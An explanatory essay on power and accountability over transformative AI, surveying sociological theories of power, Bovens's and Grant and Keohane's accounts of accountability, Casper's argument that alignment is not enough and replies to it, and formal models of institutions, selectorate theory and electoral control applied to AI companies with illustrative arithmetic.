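# Accountability and the distribution of power over transformative technologies

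## Treating AI as a question of who decides

A transformative technology changes how a whole society produces, fights, communicates or governs. Steam power and nuclear weapons are examples, and many researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to be another. The study of power and accountability over such technologies concerns who controls them, how those people gained control, how their control affects the later distribution of power, and who can correct mistakes.

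Much AI safety research focuses on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act on the goals and intentions of the people who operate it. An approach centred on power starts with those people and treats building and releasing AI systems as decisions that some people make and others have to live with. It draws on methods from political science, sociology and law, where scholars debated power long before neural networks existed.

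### Power

The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance, within a social relationship, of enforcing one's own will even against resistance, whatever that chance rests on. Power in this sense is a capacity, so a company can have power over its users without ever exercising it. Its basis could be an office, a fortune, an army or a stock of scarce chips.

Philosophers distinguish power to do things from power over people, and *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) applies the distinction to AI. An image generator gives people with little artistic skill the power to make attractive pictures, and a language model may bring some professional expertise to people who cannot afford it. Lazar worries that this kind of power is unevenly distributed, since the people with access to AI are mostly those who already have advantages. As for power over people, Alice has power over Bob if she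 can get him to do what he otherwise would not. She can do this by making his life better or worse, changing his options, or changing what he believes and wants. For example, a bank makes an applicant's life worse when its software denies him a loan.

Lazar measures power over people by its degree (how large and robust the effects are), its scope (how much of a life they touch) and its concentration (how many people are subject to the same actor). High concentration can be easy to overlook when the degree is low. For example, an actor that can move each voter's opinion by a fraction of a per cent has almost no power over any one of them, but may still decide an evenly divided election.

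The political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three ways of exercising power over others, which textbooks call the three faces of power. In the first, two sides openly want different things and one of them wins. Robert Dahl looked for this kind of power in his 1961 study of New Haven, Connecticut. He found that different groups prevailed on different issues and concluded that the city had no ruling elite. His critics Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that the powerful often win earlier, by keeping grievances off the agenda. Lukes added that people may accept an arrangement because those who gain from it have shaped their beliefs and preferences. An AI company that defeats a safety bill in parliament has won an open conflict. If it trains a dangerous model in secret, so that no legislator knows to debate it, it controls the agenda. If millions of people take advice from its chatbot,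 it may help shape what they want.

That last face is also the hardest to establish, because contented users look the same whether they formed their preferences freely or someone else shaped them. James Scott, who studied slavery, serfdom and caste, doubted that the powerful shape people's wants as thoroughly as this account implies. He found that subordinate people acted out consent in public and voiced dissent in private. Anyone who claims that a company has shaped its users' wants therefore needs evidence of what those users would otherwise have wanted, which a survey of satisfied customers cannot provide.

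In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann names four sources of power: ideological, economic, military and political. Ideological power comes from the human need for meaning and shared norms, and a search engine or chatbot gains some of it when people rely on it to learn how to vote or where to get vaccinated. Economic power comes from organising how people extract, make, distribute and consume things; Amazon has it when its algorithms match buyers with sellers. Military power is organised physical violence. Autonomous weapons are the obvious AI example, and Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, counts the soldiers who use them among the people who cannot understand an AI system's inner workings. Political power is control of the state, and the state uses AI when, in another of Lazar's examples, US immigration agents track down undocumented migrants with mass surveillance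 and data analytics.

Most social theorists treat military power as part of political power, and Ralph Schroeder's *Introduction* to a collection of essays on Mann calls Mann's separation of the two contentious. The separation is useful for AI because a company can supply an army's targeting software without holding any office of state. Mann also distinguishes distributive power, which some people exercise over others, from collective power, which people gain by cooperating. Collective power grew enormously in the twentieth century, when the number of people that farms and factories supported rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to almost 7 billion in 2010. A transformative technology tends to change both kinds of power, making a society more capable and altering who within it can command whom. Showing that the society has become more capable does not answer a complaint about who commands whom.

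A further distinction, between de jure and de facto power, applies to all of these. Formal rules assign de jure power, for example through an office, a vote or a board seat. De facto power comes from resources such as money, force, information or organisation, regardless of the rules. A company's board may have the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but someone who reads only the company's charter will misjudge who decides if the chief executive has the loyalty of the staff, the trust of the investors and a much better idea of what the newest model can do.

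### Accountability

Almost everyone favours accountability, which is part of the trouble with the word. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens compared it to a dustbin full of good intentions and proposed a narrow definition that a researcher could check against the facts. Under this definition, accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum, which is the person or body the actor answers to, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

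Bovens argued that accountability requires the possibility of consequences as well as reporting and debate, which some scholars thought were enough. Without that possibility, an actor is only handing over information, though the forum need not actually punish anyone. He preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions" so as to include ombudsmen, who in many countries have no formal power to punish but are still good at getting wrongs put right, often because parliament takes up their findings.

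The narrow definition excludes several things that companies and governments often call accountability. Transparency is a precondition for it, but publishing a document does not oblige anyone to scrutinise it. Consultation comes before a decision and involves no judgment afterwards. An AI developer that publishes a long safety report and polls the public about how its chatbot should behave has been transparent and has consulted, but it has not yet answered to anybody. Good character is not a substitute either. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in officials, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold them to account. Conscientious executives can have the virtue even if their company lacks the mechanism.

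Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, describe two models of who should hold the powerful to account. In the delegation model, power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power, while in the participation model they answer to those whom their actions affect. Many disputes about accountability come from mixing the two. World Bank officials, who answer to the states that fund and supervise the Bank, think that campaigning organisations answer to nobody. The campaigners think the same of the Bank because it does not answer to the poor people its projects affect. The same dispute can arise over AI companies. Their managers answer to shareholders by delegation, but as Grant and Keohane observe of companies in general, shareholders have little reason to object to conduct that benefits the company at outsiders' expense.

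### One decision: the release of a new model

Suppose a company has finished training a model. The safety staff report that it sometimes helps users with things the company forbids. The sales staff report that a rival will launch next month, and the chief executive sets an early release date.

Accountability for that decision begins with information, and the company has nearly all of it. A board that sees only a two-page summary is in a poor position to judge. Kun adds a difficulty specific to AI, which is that even professionals cannot fully understand how a modern system works, so a forum with complete access to the model would still have incomplete knowledge of it. The forum then questions the people who produced the test results about them and hears their reasons. Kun finds that work on accountable AI usually covers the request for information and the reply but often omits this debate.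 To reach a judgment, the forum needs a standard, such as a rule on how often a model may comply with forbidden requests before the company must withhold it. Consequences follow the judgment. Kun adds a further step, updating the AI system itself, reasoning that the purpose of looking back is to improve later conduct.

Several forums may be watching the same release. Grant and Keohane list seven mechanisms of accountability that operate in world politics, where no global electorate exists. They devised the list for bodies such as the World Bank and the United Nations; the right-hand column below applies it to the release.

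| Mechanism | Who holds the actor to account | Cost to the actor | In the release of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of the organisation | Loss of career opportunities | The board dismisses the chief executive |
| Supervisory | States, over the organisations they set up | Limits on action, loss of office | A regulator restricts what the company may deploy |
| Fiscal | Funding agencies | Smaller budget | A public funder withholds its next grant |
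| Legal | Courts | From restricted authority to criminal penalties | A court awards damages to people the model harmed |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Dearer capital, lost sales | Business customers move to a rival |
| Peer | Comparable organisations | Weaker ties and less support | Outside testers refuse to work with the company again |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Loss of prestige | Press coverage makes recruitment harder |

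These accountability mechanisms differ greatly in strength. Grant and Keohane judge that companies face supervision and law at home, but only markets and reputation at the global level. Those pressures most affect brand-name firms that could lose consumers, such as Nike when activists attacked its contractors' sweatshops. By that reasoning, a company that sells a famous chatbot has more to fear from a bad release than one that supplies models for other businesses to sell under their own names. Kun concluded in 2025 that neither market pressure nor legal requirements were strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable. He contrasted them with networking equipment, whose makers submit to compatibility tests because nobody would buy a router that works with only some devices.

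Grant and Keohane hold that accountability always operates after the fact, although the prospect of a sanction can deter an actor beforehand. They call a power to block a decision in advance a check or balance, so in the US Constitution they count the president's veto as a check and impeachment as accountability. Bovens, by contrast, counts a forum's veto among the consequences. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can withdraw the model when a forum objects, so judgment after release may come early enough. But if the company releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, it cannot recall the copies people have made. The constraint then has to be deterrence or a check before release.

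### Three questions

The release is one step in a longer sequence, which three questions cover: how the actor acquired its power, how its use of that power affects who holds power later, and what constrains the actor.

The company above probably acquired its power through investors' money, scarce engineers and compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Public contracts or favours may also have helped. Using that power can increase or reduce it. A successful release brings in revenue that pays for more compute and attracts customers who then find it costly to leave. The company might also spend some of the revenue on entrenchment, the use of present power to make its later loss or reversal unlikely, for example by lobbying for licence rules that only large firms can meet. Publishing the model's parameters would have given competitors some of the company's advantage.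 Any of the seven mechanisms might constrain the company, and much depends on whose support the chief executive needs to stay in office (political scientists call these people the winning coalition).

The answers affect one another over time, so assessing them at a single moment is misleading. A regulator may be an effective forum this year but a weak one in five years if the industry hires its staff and writes its rules, a process political scientists call regulatory capture.

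### Why obedient systems are not enough

In a *Nature* column, *Don’t ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair*, Pratyusha Kalluri (2020) urged AI researchers to ask how AI shifts power. Kalluri considers "good" and "fair" so broad that they can describe any system. The column warns that "an indifferent field serves the powerful". Researchers mostly work to give decision-makers more accurate information, and few work for the people the data describe, who would need ways to investigate, contest or influence an AI system, or have it dismantled. As an example of this neglected work, Kalluri cites Our Data Bodies, an advocacy group that proposes ways for people to protect their personal data when they deal with US fair-housing and child-protection services.

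The question is a good one, but it does not tell us how to distinguish bad shifts of power from good ones. Lazar cautions that power is everywhere and not necessarily bad. For example, a shift of power towards a court that protects tenants might be welcome.

The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper quotes Kalluri in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025) and builds a fuller argument.

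1. If AI becomes highly transformative and humanity survives the change, either some coalition monopolises it worldwide or it spreads to many actors.
2. Spread is likelier. Existing structures of global power resist overthrow, past transformative technologies have spread, and AI shows signs of doing the same. In the 1940s nuclear weapons could have allowed a form of world control, and no state achieved it.
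3. Once the technology has spread, it is almost inevitable that some frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the best current level, will be malicious or reckless.
4. A catastrophe can come from the choices of identifiable people, anywhere between pure accident and clear intent. It can also come from the combined effects of many systems with no culprit, as in gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence while AI takes over more of the economy and the state.
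5. Alignment is therefore sufficient for safety only if no catastrophe comes from such combined effects and the people in control of AI are reliably benevolent and responsible.

Casper thinks both conditions are highly uncertain. His main example is nuclear technology. Engineers have almost solved its "alignment" problem, since reactors produce energy and bombs destroy cities when their operators want them to. The remaining danger is war, which is an institutional problem. He concludes that the safety community should focus on government capacity, transparency and accountability, and preparation for disasters.

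The claim that AI will spread is the least secure of these steps, since it rests on a few precedents, but the main conclusion does not need it. If one coalition did monopolise AI, safety would depend on that coalition's character, and a system that faithfully obeyed a reckless ruler would be worse than one that often failed him. Nobody can guarantee that the people who control AI will be benevolent, but making them accountable to a forum that can question and remove them reduces how benevolent they need to be. Casper also suspects that companies that profit from AI find it convenient for people to fear the AI rather than the companies. That may be true, but it does not affect how hard alignment is.

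Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI and economics, reached a related position. He attributes the risk to poor institutions, including brittle legal and social structures, unpredictable law and bad incentives. He rejects two other ways of framing it, one as a race between AI capabilities and AI safety that ends in doom or rescue, and the other as a coup by rogue AIs, which alignment would prevent by removing their wish to revolt. He still considers alignment a problem, but thinks the effort put into it depends on what developers stand to gain or lose. He expects any coup to pit some humans and AIs against other humans and AIs, so he would look for its causes in institutions before looking at the AIs' values.

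Barnett and Casper, however, want different institutions. Casper wants checks and balances on AI. Barnett thinks an AI-dominated world is more or less unavoidable, warns that constraint may only delay it, and wants institutions that manage the transition smoothly. He cites Qing China as a warning, because its rigid institutions delayed industrialisation and left the country open to subjugation by foreign powers. One reader replied that Barnett's proposals sounded reasonable in the abstract but would look less appealing once he spelled out the mechanisms. That objection seems fair, since most institutions would like to be described as "flexible yet resilient".

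### The objections to Casper

Casper's essay drew replies on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. A commenter who works on technical alignment denied that people in the field believe alignment is sufficient. He wrote that nearly all of them also talk about governance and competitive races. Casper answered that large parts of the community act as though they believed it. The commenter pointed to organisations that had moved from technical work into governance, and said it was circular to define the community as the people doing technical work and then complain that they do technical work. The commenter has the stronger argument, but the dispute is about who holds the view. The premise that alignment is insufficient is stronger after the exchange because both sides accept it.

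The same commenter's more fundamental objection was that alignment may be necessary even if it is insufficient. Without it, he argued, more and more people will possess a profitable recipe for ever more powerful systems that do not care whether people live or die. He wrote that the Wuhan Institute of Virology studies potential pandemic viruses under inadequate precautions, but that inventing laboratories with better precautions was still worthwhile, because someone has to devise the safe practices that others then get people to follow.

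Casper replied that he was not against alignment solutions. He complained that frontier companies and their allies focus on alignment out of proportion to its usefulness, and that progress on it also speeds up AI development and makes misuse more dangerous. He answered the question of necessity by saying that alignment techniques are more likely than not good enough already. This is an estimate, and he supported it only with the observation that catastrophes seldom begin with people who follow the best safety practice of their day. That observation is weak evidence about systems unlike any that people have yet operated, and the commenter expects future AI to differ from today's in ways that make alignment much harder. Casper has shown that alignment is not enough, but the objection stands because he has not shown that the world can do without more of it.

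Another commenter objected to the word "neverending". He argued that people or their successors can solve most coordination problems by being smarter. Within a few decades, he said, systems far more capable than humans will have changed institutions so much that today's difficulties will be obsolete. He thought what matters is whether those successors share our preferences, which he considered largely a technical question. Casper took this to mean that ordinary institutions would lose control to some small regime, an idea he considers unlikely and a convenient excuse for harmful actions. The commenter said he had not meant that, and Casper apologised for part of the misreading but never answered the claim that greater intelligence can solve most coordination problems.

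Smarter systems might well help when coordination fails because people cannot work out a good agreement or verify that others are keeping it. Other failures come from opposed interests rather than a lack of ability. If a ruler wants to stay in office and the public wants him gone, a very capable system will help whichever of them controls it. The objection does weaken the idea that the institutional struggle must last forever. But it does not address the next few decades, and if those decades settle what the successors are like, it matters more who makes the decisions during them.

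### Two conditions and some arithmetic

Suppose a good outcome requires both that AI systems do what their operators intend and that somebody can correct the operators. If the first has a probability of 0.8, the second has a probability of 0.4, and the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The 0.8 and 0.4 are illustrative, and nobody has measured either one.

With a 0.8 chance that systems obey and a 0.4 chance that operators can be corrected, the product is 0.32. Raising the chance that operators can be corrected to 0.5 gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, a gain of 0.08. Raising the chance that systems obey to 0.9 gives 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, a gain of 0.04. The gain from improving either condition is proportional to the chance of the other, so the same increase helps more when applied to the less likely one. If systems always obeyed but operators were no easier to correct, the product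 would be 0.40.

Casper's critic could accept all of this but put the chance of obedience at 0.2. The joint chance is then 0.08, and an increase of 0.1 now adds 0.04 if it goes to alignment and 0.02 if it goes to accountability. Much of their dispute is about which condition is further from being met. Resources matter too, since raising one chance by 0.1 may take far more of them than raising the other.

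Without the assumption of independence, the original figures allow a joint chance anywhere from 0.20 to 0.40, depending on how the conditions are related. They might support each other, because a developer that answers to a competent regulator has more reason to spend on making its systems reliable. They might also conflict. An obedient AI system can replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal used to restrain a ruler, so better alignment could make the person in charge harder to correct. If raising the chance of obedience to 0.9 lowered the chance of correction, given obedience, from 0.4 to 0.35, the joint chance would fall slightly, from 0.32 to 0.315.

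The calculation is also based on a single controller, whereas Casper expects many. If three developers each have an independent 0.4 chance of being correctable and a good outcome needs all three, the chance for the group is 0.064. Multiplying by a 0.8 chance of obedience for the whole group gives about 0.05. This low figure depends on the assumption that one bad controller is enough to prevent a good outcome. If the other two can contain a bad one, having several controllers may be safer than having one.

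## Formal models of how power renews itself and when it is checked

Multiplying the chance that AI systems obey by the chance that somebody can correct their operators does not explain what determines the second chance. Economists and political scientists have formal models of this. A formal model is a small set of assumptions about what people want and can do, from which conclusions follow by logic or algebra. The assumptions have to be tested separately, but the model shows which of them a conclusion depends on, which is useful when a new technology may change some of them. The classic models are about kings, presidents and legislators, so their fit to an AI company or an AI-equipped state has to be checked case by case.

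### How today's power writes tomorrow's rules

*Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) attributes the large differences in wealth between countries to their institutions, meaning the rules under which a society operates. Economic institutions include property rights and access to markets, while political institutions include the form of government and the limits on those who run it. The paper's model divides time into periods, with t for the present one and t + 1 for the next.

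1. Political institutions at t determine who has de jure power at t.
2. The distribution of resources at t determines who has de facto power at t.
3. The two kinds of power together determine economic institutions at t. People disagree about these institutions because each arrangement makes different people rich, and the stronger side gets its way.
4. Economic institutions at t determine how well the economy performs and who holds resources at t + 1.
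5. The people who hold power at t also choose the political institutions of t + 1.

The next period begins with those new institutions and resources, and the steps repeat. De facto power also depends on whether a group can act together when each member would rather let the others take the risk. Acemoglu and colleagues mostly leave this out, because no satisfactory theory explains when groups succeed in acting together.

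Power tends to renew itself in this model. Officeholders keep the rules that put them in office, and rich groups use their wealth to get rules that keep them rich. Only a large shift in de facto power can break the pattern, and new technologies are among the shocks that can cause such a shift.

In the main example, the shock was Atlantic trade, which opened to five European countries around 1500. The strong crowns of Spain and Portugal monopolized colonial trade, so the profits went to them and their allies. The English crown was weaker. Parliament blocked its attempts to create similar monopolies, and the profits went to a large class of private merchants. Those merchants helped pay for Parliament's army in the Civil War of the 1640s and for William of Orange's invasion in 1688, after which Parliament controlled taxation. The same opportunity therefore strengthened kings in some countries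 and their opponents in others, depending on who was free to exploit it. This suggests that the rules in force when AI arrives may matter as much as the technology itself.

English kings could not simply grant secure property rights and tax the resulting growth, because they could not make a credible commitment to respect those rights. A king who holds all the power can break his promises later, as medieval kings often did when they defaulted on their debts, and no third party enforces a state's promises. Subjects could rely on the king's promise only if he gave up some of his power, which he did not want to do.

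The same difficulty explains why people who gain power for a short time rush to change the constitution. General Pinochet's coup in Chile in 1973 succeeded in unusually favourable conditions, including a world economic crisis and encouragement from the United States. He could not count on such conditions returning, so in 1980 he turned his de facto power into de jure power by rewriting the constitution to preserve the army's influence.

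### Why elites conceded the vote

Acemoglu and colleagues use the commitment problem to explain the spread of voting in nineteenth-century Britain. After years of riots, the Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate from 492,700 to 806,000, or about 14.5 per cent of adult men. Earl Grey, the prime minister, said he was "reforming to preserve and not to overthrow". A second act in 1867 raised the number of voters from 1.36 million to 2.48 million, and after a third in 1884 about 60 per cent of men could vote.

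An elite facing a possible revolution can repress it, offer better policies or share power. If it only promises better policies, it can break the promise once the threat passes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reform is worth 10 a year to the poor, that they can organise a serious threat in only one year out of five, and that the elite honours its promise only in those years. The promise is then worth 2 a year on average. If the poor expect a revolution to bring them 6 a year, the promise will not stop them. Sharing power by giving them the vote will, because they can then secure the reform every year.

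Repression would also have prevented revolution, but in Britain it would have been difficult and destructive. By 1867 about 70 per cent of the population lived in towns, where people could organise, and much of the country's wealth consisted of factories and skills that fighting would destroy. Elites in agrarian societies had more reason to repress, because there was less to destroy and voters might redistribute the land. Many elites in Latin America relied on repression for much longer.

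The British story fits the model well, but it was chosen as an illustration, so it is not an independent test. The paper acknowledges that the framework is mostly verbal and that nobody yet has a satisfactory account of how institutions persist for centuries, and it considers the field a long way from being able to give policy advice.

AI could remove the conditions that made elites concede. Strikes would pose little threat if machines did most of the work, and repression would cost less and destroy less if machines did the policing. The model would still apply, but it would predict that elites repress or do nothing in cases where it once predicted reform.

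Other changes would undermine the model itself. It assumes that institutions and the distribution of resources usually change slowly. If AI moved a large share of a country's wealth to one company in a year or two, the company might act before any law adjusted, and an observer could predict little from the initial institutions. The commitment problem might also weaken. A ruler could make his promise more believable by handing enforcement of an agreement to AI systems trained to refuse orders that violate it, but only if he could not have them retrained. The model's groups also consist of people, so if AI systems pursued aims of their own, the model would leave out one of the parties.

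### Rulers answer to those they need

Selectorate theory, developed by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, focuses on a single ruler. The selectorate is everyone with some chance of playing a part in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. In examples from the lecture slides *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), the selectorate in a democracy is the adult citizens, and the winning coalition is a majority or plurality of voters. In a one-party state, the selectorate is the party members, and the winning coalition is the central committee.

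A one-period version with only private rewards is enough to show the mechanism. Let R be the leader's revenue, S the number of people in the selectorate and W the number in the winning coalition. A challenger wants to replace the leader, who loses power if any member of the coalition defects.

1. The challenger can offer all of R to his own coalition, which comes to R/W for each member.
2. He cannot credibly promise anyone a place in it. Each person in the selectorate has a chance of W/S of ending up inside.
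3. A supporter who defects can therefore expect W/S × R/W = R/S.
4. The leader's current supporters are sure of their places, so he needs to pay each of them only R/S.
5. He pays W people, which costs WR/S in total, and keeps R − WR/S = R(1 − W/S).

With R = 100 and S = 1,000, each supporter costs 0.1. A leader who needs 500 supporters spends 50 and keeps 50, while one who needs 50 spends 5 and keeps 95. Each supporter gets the same amount in both cases, and the second leader keeps more because he has fewer people to pay.

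The formula also implies that a large selectorate helps a ruler with a small coalition. If S were 100 instead of 1,000, a leader who needed 50 people would have to give them half of the revenue. When many people could replace him, each supporter knows that he would probably have no place under the next ruler, so he stays loyal for a small share.

The full model adds public goods, such as clean water, that benefit everyone. Suppose one public good costs p and is worth 1 to each person. The leader can please the coalition more cheaply with the public good than with private payments when p is less than W. The challenger, who has to appeal to people unsure of their places in his coalition, offers it whenever p is less than S. Let p = 60, with R and S as before. The challenger's offer is then worth 1 for the public good plus (100 − 60)/1,000 = 0.04 in expected private payments, so the leader has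 to give each supporter 1.04. With W = 500, he buys the public good and pays each supporter 0.04, which costs 60 + 20 = 80. With W = 50, he omits the public good and pays each supporter 1.04 privately, which costs 52.

| | Coalition of 500 | Coalition of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Private rewards only: leader keeps | 50 | 95 |
| Public good available: leader keeps | 20 | 48 |
| Does the leader provide it? | Yes | No |

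In the right-hand column, the selectorate goes without something worth 1,000 to its members that would have cost 60. Even a kind leader would have less for himself if he spent more than he needed to, and the model assumes he cares only about what he keeps. *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* summarises the result for small coalitions by calling good policy bad politics.

Later versions add other kinds of rival and let leaders choose how much to tax. *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a Harvard Growth Lab talk on the theory, includes revolutionaries and coup plotters as well as ordinary challengers. Revolutionaries come from outside the coalition, so a leader cannot remove the danger by paying the coalition. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith analyse two ways he can respond. He can suppress the public goods that help people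 organise, such as freedom of assembly and information, or he can appease people with more public goods. His choice depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from, which is why researchers compare states funded by oil with states funded by taxes.

### When machines replace supporters

The theory applies directly to AI. Suppose a ruler needs 500 officers and officials because nobody else can run the army and collect the taxes, and AI systems then take over the work of 450 of them. In the simplified model, his share rises from 50 to 95 without a coup or any change in the law. Something similar could happen in a company. A chief executive who depends on a few hundred researchers has to care what they think of a planned release, but less so once AI systems do most of the research.

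This inference depends on counting W correctly. Most employees were never in the winning coalition, since a ruler can lose many clerks and stay in office. Automation frees him from accountability only when it replaces people whose refusal to cooperate could have removed him from office. Where the law fixes the coalition's size, as when a president needs a majority of the votes, replacing soldiers or staff does not reduce W unless the ruler can also ignore the election.

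The formula also assumes that every supporter is easy to replace. Let k be the chance that a current supporter would have a place in the challenger's coalition. The leader must then pay each supporter k × R/W, and he keeps R(1 − k). In the basic model k equals W/S, but any challenger would need a company that makes the only suitable chips, or engineers who alone can maintain the system, so for them k is close to 1. If k were 1 for all 50 remaining supporters, the leader would have to pay them the entire 100 and would keep nothing. Looking only at the number of supporters would therefore be badly misleading, because AI could reduce the number of people a ruler needs and still make him more dependent on them.

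It also leaves out supporters who act together or from conviction. An AI system that reliably refused to fire on protesters would restrain a ruler somewhat as a reluctant army does, although it could not be bribed. Whoever could retrain the system would become a very important supporter.

### What stops an officeholder from abusing the office

Selectorate theory concerns whom a leader has to please. A related group of models takes the forum as given, usually the voters, and considers how well it can control someone whose interests differ from its own. The logic fits in one inequality. Let G be what an officeholder gains from an abuse, q the chance of detection, C the value of keeping the office and F any further penalty, such as a fine or a prison sentence. If detection always leads to removal and the penalty, the officeholder refrains when

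q(C + F) ≥ G.

With C + F = 10 and G = 3, a detection chance (q) of 0.2 gives an expected loss of 2, which is too little to deter the abuse. A chance of 0.4 gives an expected loss of 4, which is enough. The threshold is 0.3. The inequality q(C + F) > G simplifies two older models, one mainly about C and the other mainly about q.

Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, assumed that voters can see what the government does. A politician can draw extra income from his office, for example through favours from overpaid contractors. Voters decide how much they will tolerate before they throw him out. Let M be the most he could take in a term, A the amount voters allow, s his salary, w the pay he could earn elsewhere and b the value today of 1 received next term, which is below 1 because people discount the future. A politician who wants one more term accepts the voters' limit if

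M − A ≤ b(M + s − w).

The left side is the income he gives up now, and the right side is what he would lose next term if voters removed him. The lowest limit he will accept is A = (1 − b)M + b(w − s). If M = 10, b = 0.8 and the salary equals outside pay, voters can hold him to 2 out of a possible 10. Longer terms delay the punishment. If that lowers b to 0.5, voters have to tolerate 5. Raising his salary by 1 at b = 0.8 lowers the amount from 2 to 1.2. Barro therefore argued that the public will generally want to pay politicians more than the minimum that would attract candidates, since the threat of removal has no force when the office is worth no more than the alternative.

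The weak point is the last term in office, when a politician who plans to retire takes the full M because voters can no longer threaten him. Barro mentions a remedy from the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler, a pension that the officeholder forfeits for misconduct. In the simpler inequality, the pension raises F when C has fallen to zero. Political parties may also help by reserving later appointments for those who behaved well.

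In *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986), an officeholder learns how favourable circumstances are, represented by a number θ, and then chooses an effort a. Voters see only the result, aθ, so they cannot tell hard work from good luck. They re-elect him if the result reaches a standard K, which requires an effort of K/θ. When circumstances are so bad that this effort would outweigh the value of office, he does nothing. If voters set K too high, he gives up too often, and if they set it too low, he works less than he would be willing to. In the simplest version, where every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely and each unit of effort lowers his payoff by one unit, he does nothing half of the time even under the best standard voters can set.

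Ferejohn found that voters' control also depends on what politicians can expect after losing office. A politician whose party will probably return to power at the next election has less to fear from defeat, so voters in a strict two-party system control their representatives less well than voters with many parties to choose from. The same reasoning applies to an AI executive who, if dismissed, could take an equally powerful job at a competitor.

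Voters can also lose all control over an officeholder when they want different things. If each demands a separate benefit and he needs only a majority, he will satisfy the majority that asks for least and ignore everyone else. Any voter left out then does better by asking for less than someone in that majority, and the undercutting continues until everybody asks for nothing. Voters recover control if they agree to judge him by a common measure, such as the state of the whole economy. Countries that compete to host data centres could end up in the same position as Ferejohn's voters if an AI company needs only some of them, since each has a reason to demand slightly less oversight than its neighbours. Agreeing on a shared standard would remedy this too.

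### Choosing good people as well as punishing bad conduct

In both models politicians are identical, and elections work only through the threat of punishment. Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, pointed out that voters may also use elections to choose good types, meaning politicians who are competent or share the voters' aims. A politician who shares those aims would behave well even if nobody could punish him.

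Voters' efforts to select good politicians can interfere with their ability to punish bad results. When all politicians are alike, voters lose nothing by dismissing one after a bad result, so the threat of dismissal is believable. But if voters think the incumbent has a 70 per cent chance of being a good type and a typical challenger has 50 per cent, one bad result may lower their estimate of the incumbent only to 60 per cent, so they keep him. If he foresees this, the threat no longer deters him. The two purposes do not always conflict, however. A politician who is not yet known to be good has a reason to work hard, because good results improve his reputation.

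More recently, *Political accountability under moral hazard* (Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos, 2025) considers how the threat of removal should change over a politician's career. It concludes that voters do best when good performance makes a politician more secure in office. First-term politicians are then among the most vulnerable and the hardest-working. Giving a long-serving politician the benefit of the doubt may be sensible, but doing the same for the head of an AI company is more worrying if its products become more dangerous each year.

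### Where deterrence breaks down for AI

An AI company can change every term of the inequality. Outsiders may be unable to see how it uses a model internally, which lowers q, while better auditing tools could raise it. As AI becomes more valuable, the post of chief executive does too, which raises C, but the possible gain G also rises. If G reaches 12 while C + F stays at 10, even certain detection is not enough.

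Someone also has to act on what is detected. If an auditor has a 0.4 chance of discovering an abuse but the board or regulator acts on only half of the findings, the chance that an abuse is both discovered and acted on is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the check in the earlier example fails again. Better monitoring therefore doesn't improve accountability at an AI company that ignores the results.

The most serious failure occurs when an official escapes the forum altogether. Barro and Ferejohn did not allow for this, since in their models the next election takes place whatever the officeholder does. An official who uses AI to rig an election or take over the army loses C + F only if he fails, because nobody can remove or punish him once he succeeds. Detection then deters him only if it comes early enough to stop him, so the forum needs a check before the act. Selecting trustworthy people also becomes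 more important, although the selectors have to judge them before they have had a chance to abuse such power.

### A lead that feeds on itself

The size of G depends partly on how far one actor can get ahead of the others. The following illustration uses invented numbers and is not a forecast. Let L be a frontier developer's lead over its nearest rival, in months. Each year, feedback increases the lead by a fraction f, because a better product brings in revenue for more compute and the developer's own AI speeds up its research. Diffusion then removes a fraction d of the result, as rivals copy the developer's methods, hire away its staff and study its publications. The lead is therefore multiplied each year by (1 + f)(1 − d).

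With f = 0.5 and d = 0.4, the lead is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 each year, so it shrinks by 10 per cent. Raising f to 0.8 while diffusion stays at 0.4 changes the factor to 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08, and the lead grows by 8 per cent a year.

| Lead in months | At the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.5, d = 0.4 | 12 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| f = 0.8, d = 0.4 | 12 | 17.6 | 25.9 |

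The two companies look much the same in the first year, when one lead falls to 10.8 months and the other rises to about 13. Whether a lead grows or shrinks over time depends on whether the factor is above or below 1, and at d = 0.4 it equals 1 when f = 0.67. Raising the diffusion rate d from 0.40 to 0.45 would lower the faster company's factor from 1.08 to 0.99, so its lead would slowly shrink. People who disagree about whether AI will concentrate power may therefore disagree only slightly about f and d. Researchers can measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, but the size of a lead at one moment is not enough to determine f and d separately.

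The weakest assumption is that the rates are constant. Feedback may slow down as research gets harder. Rivals far behind may find more to copy, in which case d rises with L and the lead settles at some finite size. Theft of the trained model could wipe out most of the lead in a day. A long lead also gives no power over anyone unless it produces something people need or fear. If a year-old model is good enough for nearly every customer and army, being two years ahead is worth little.

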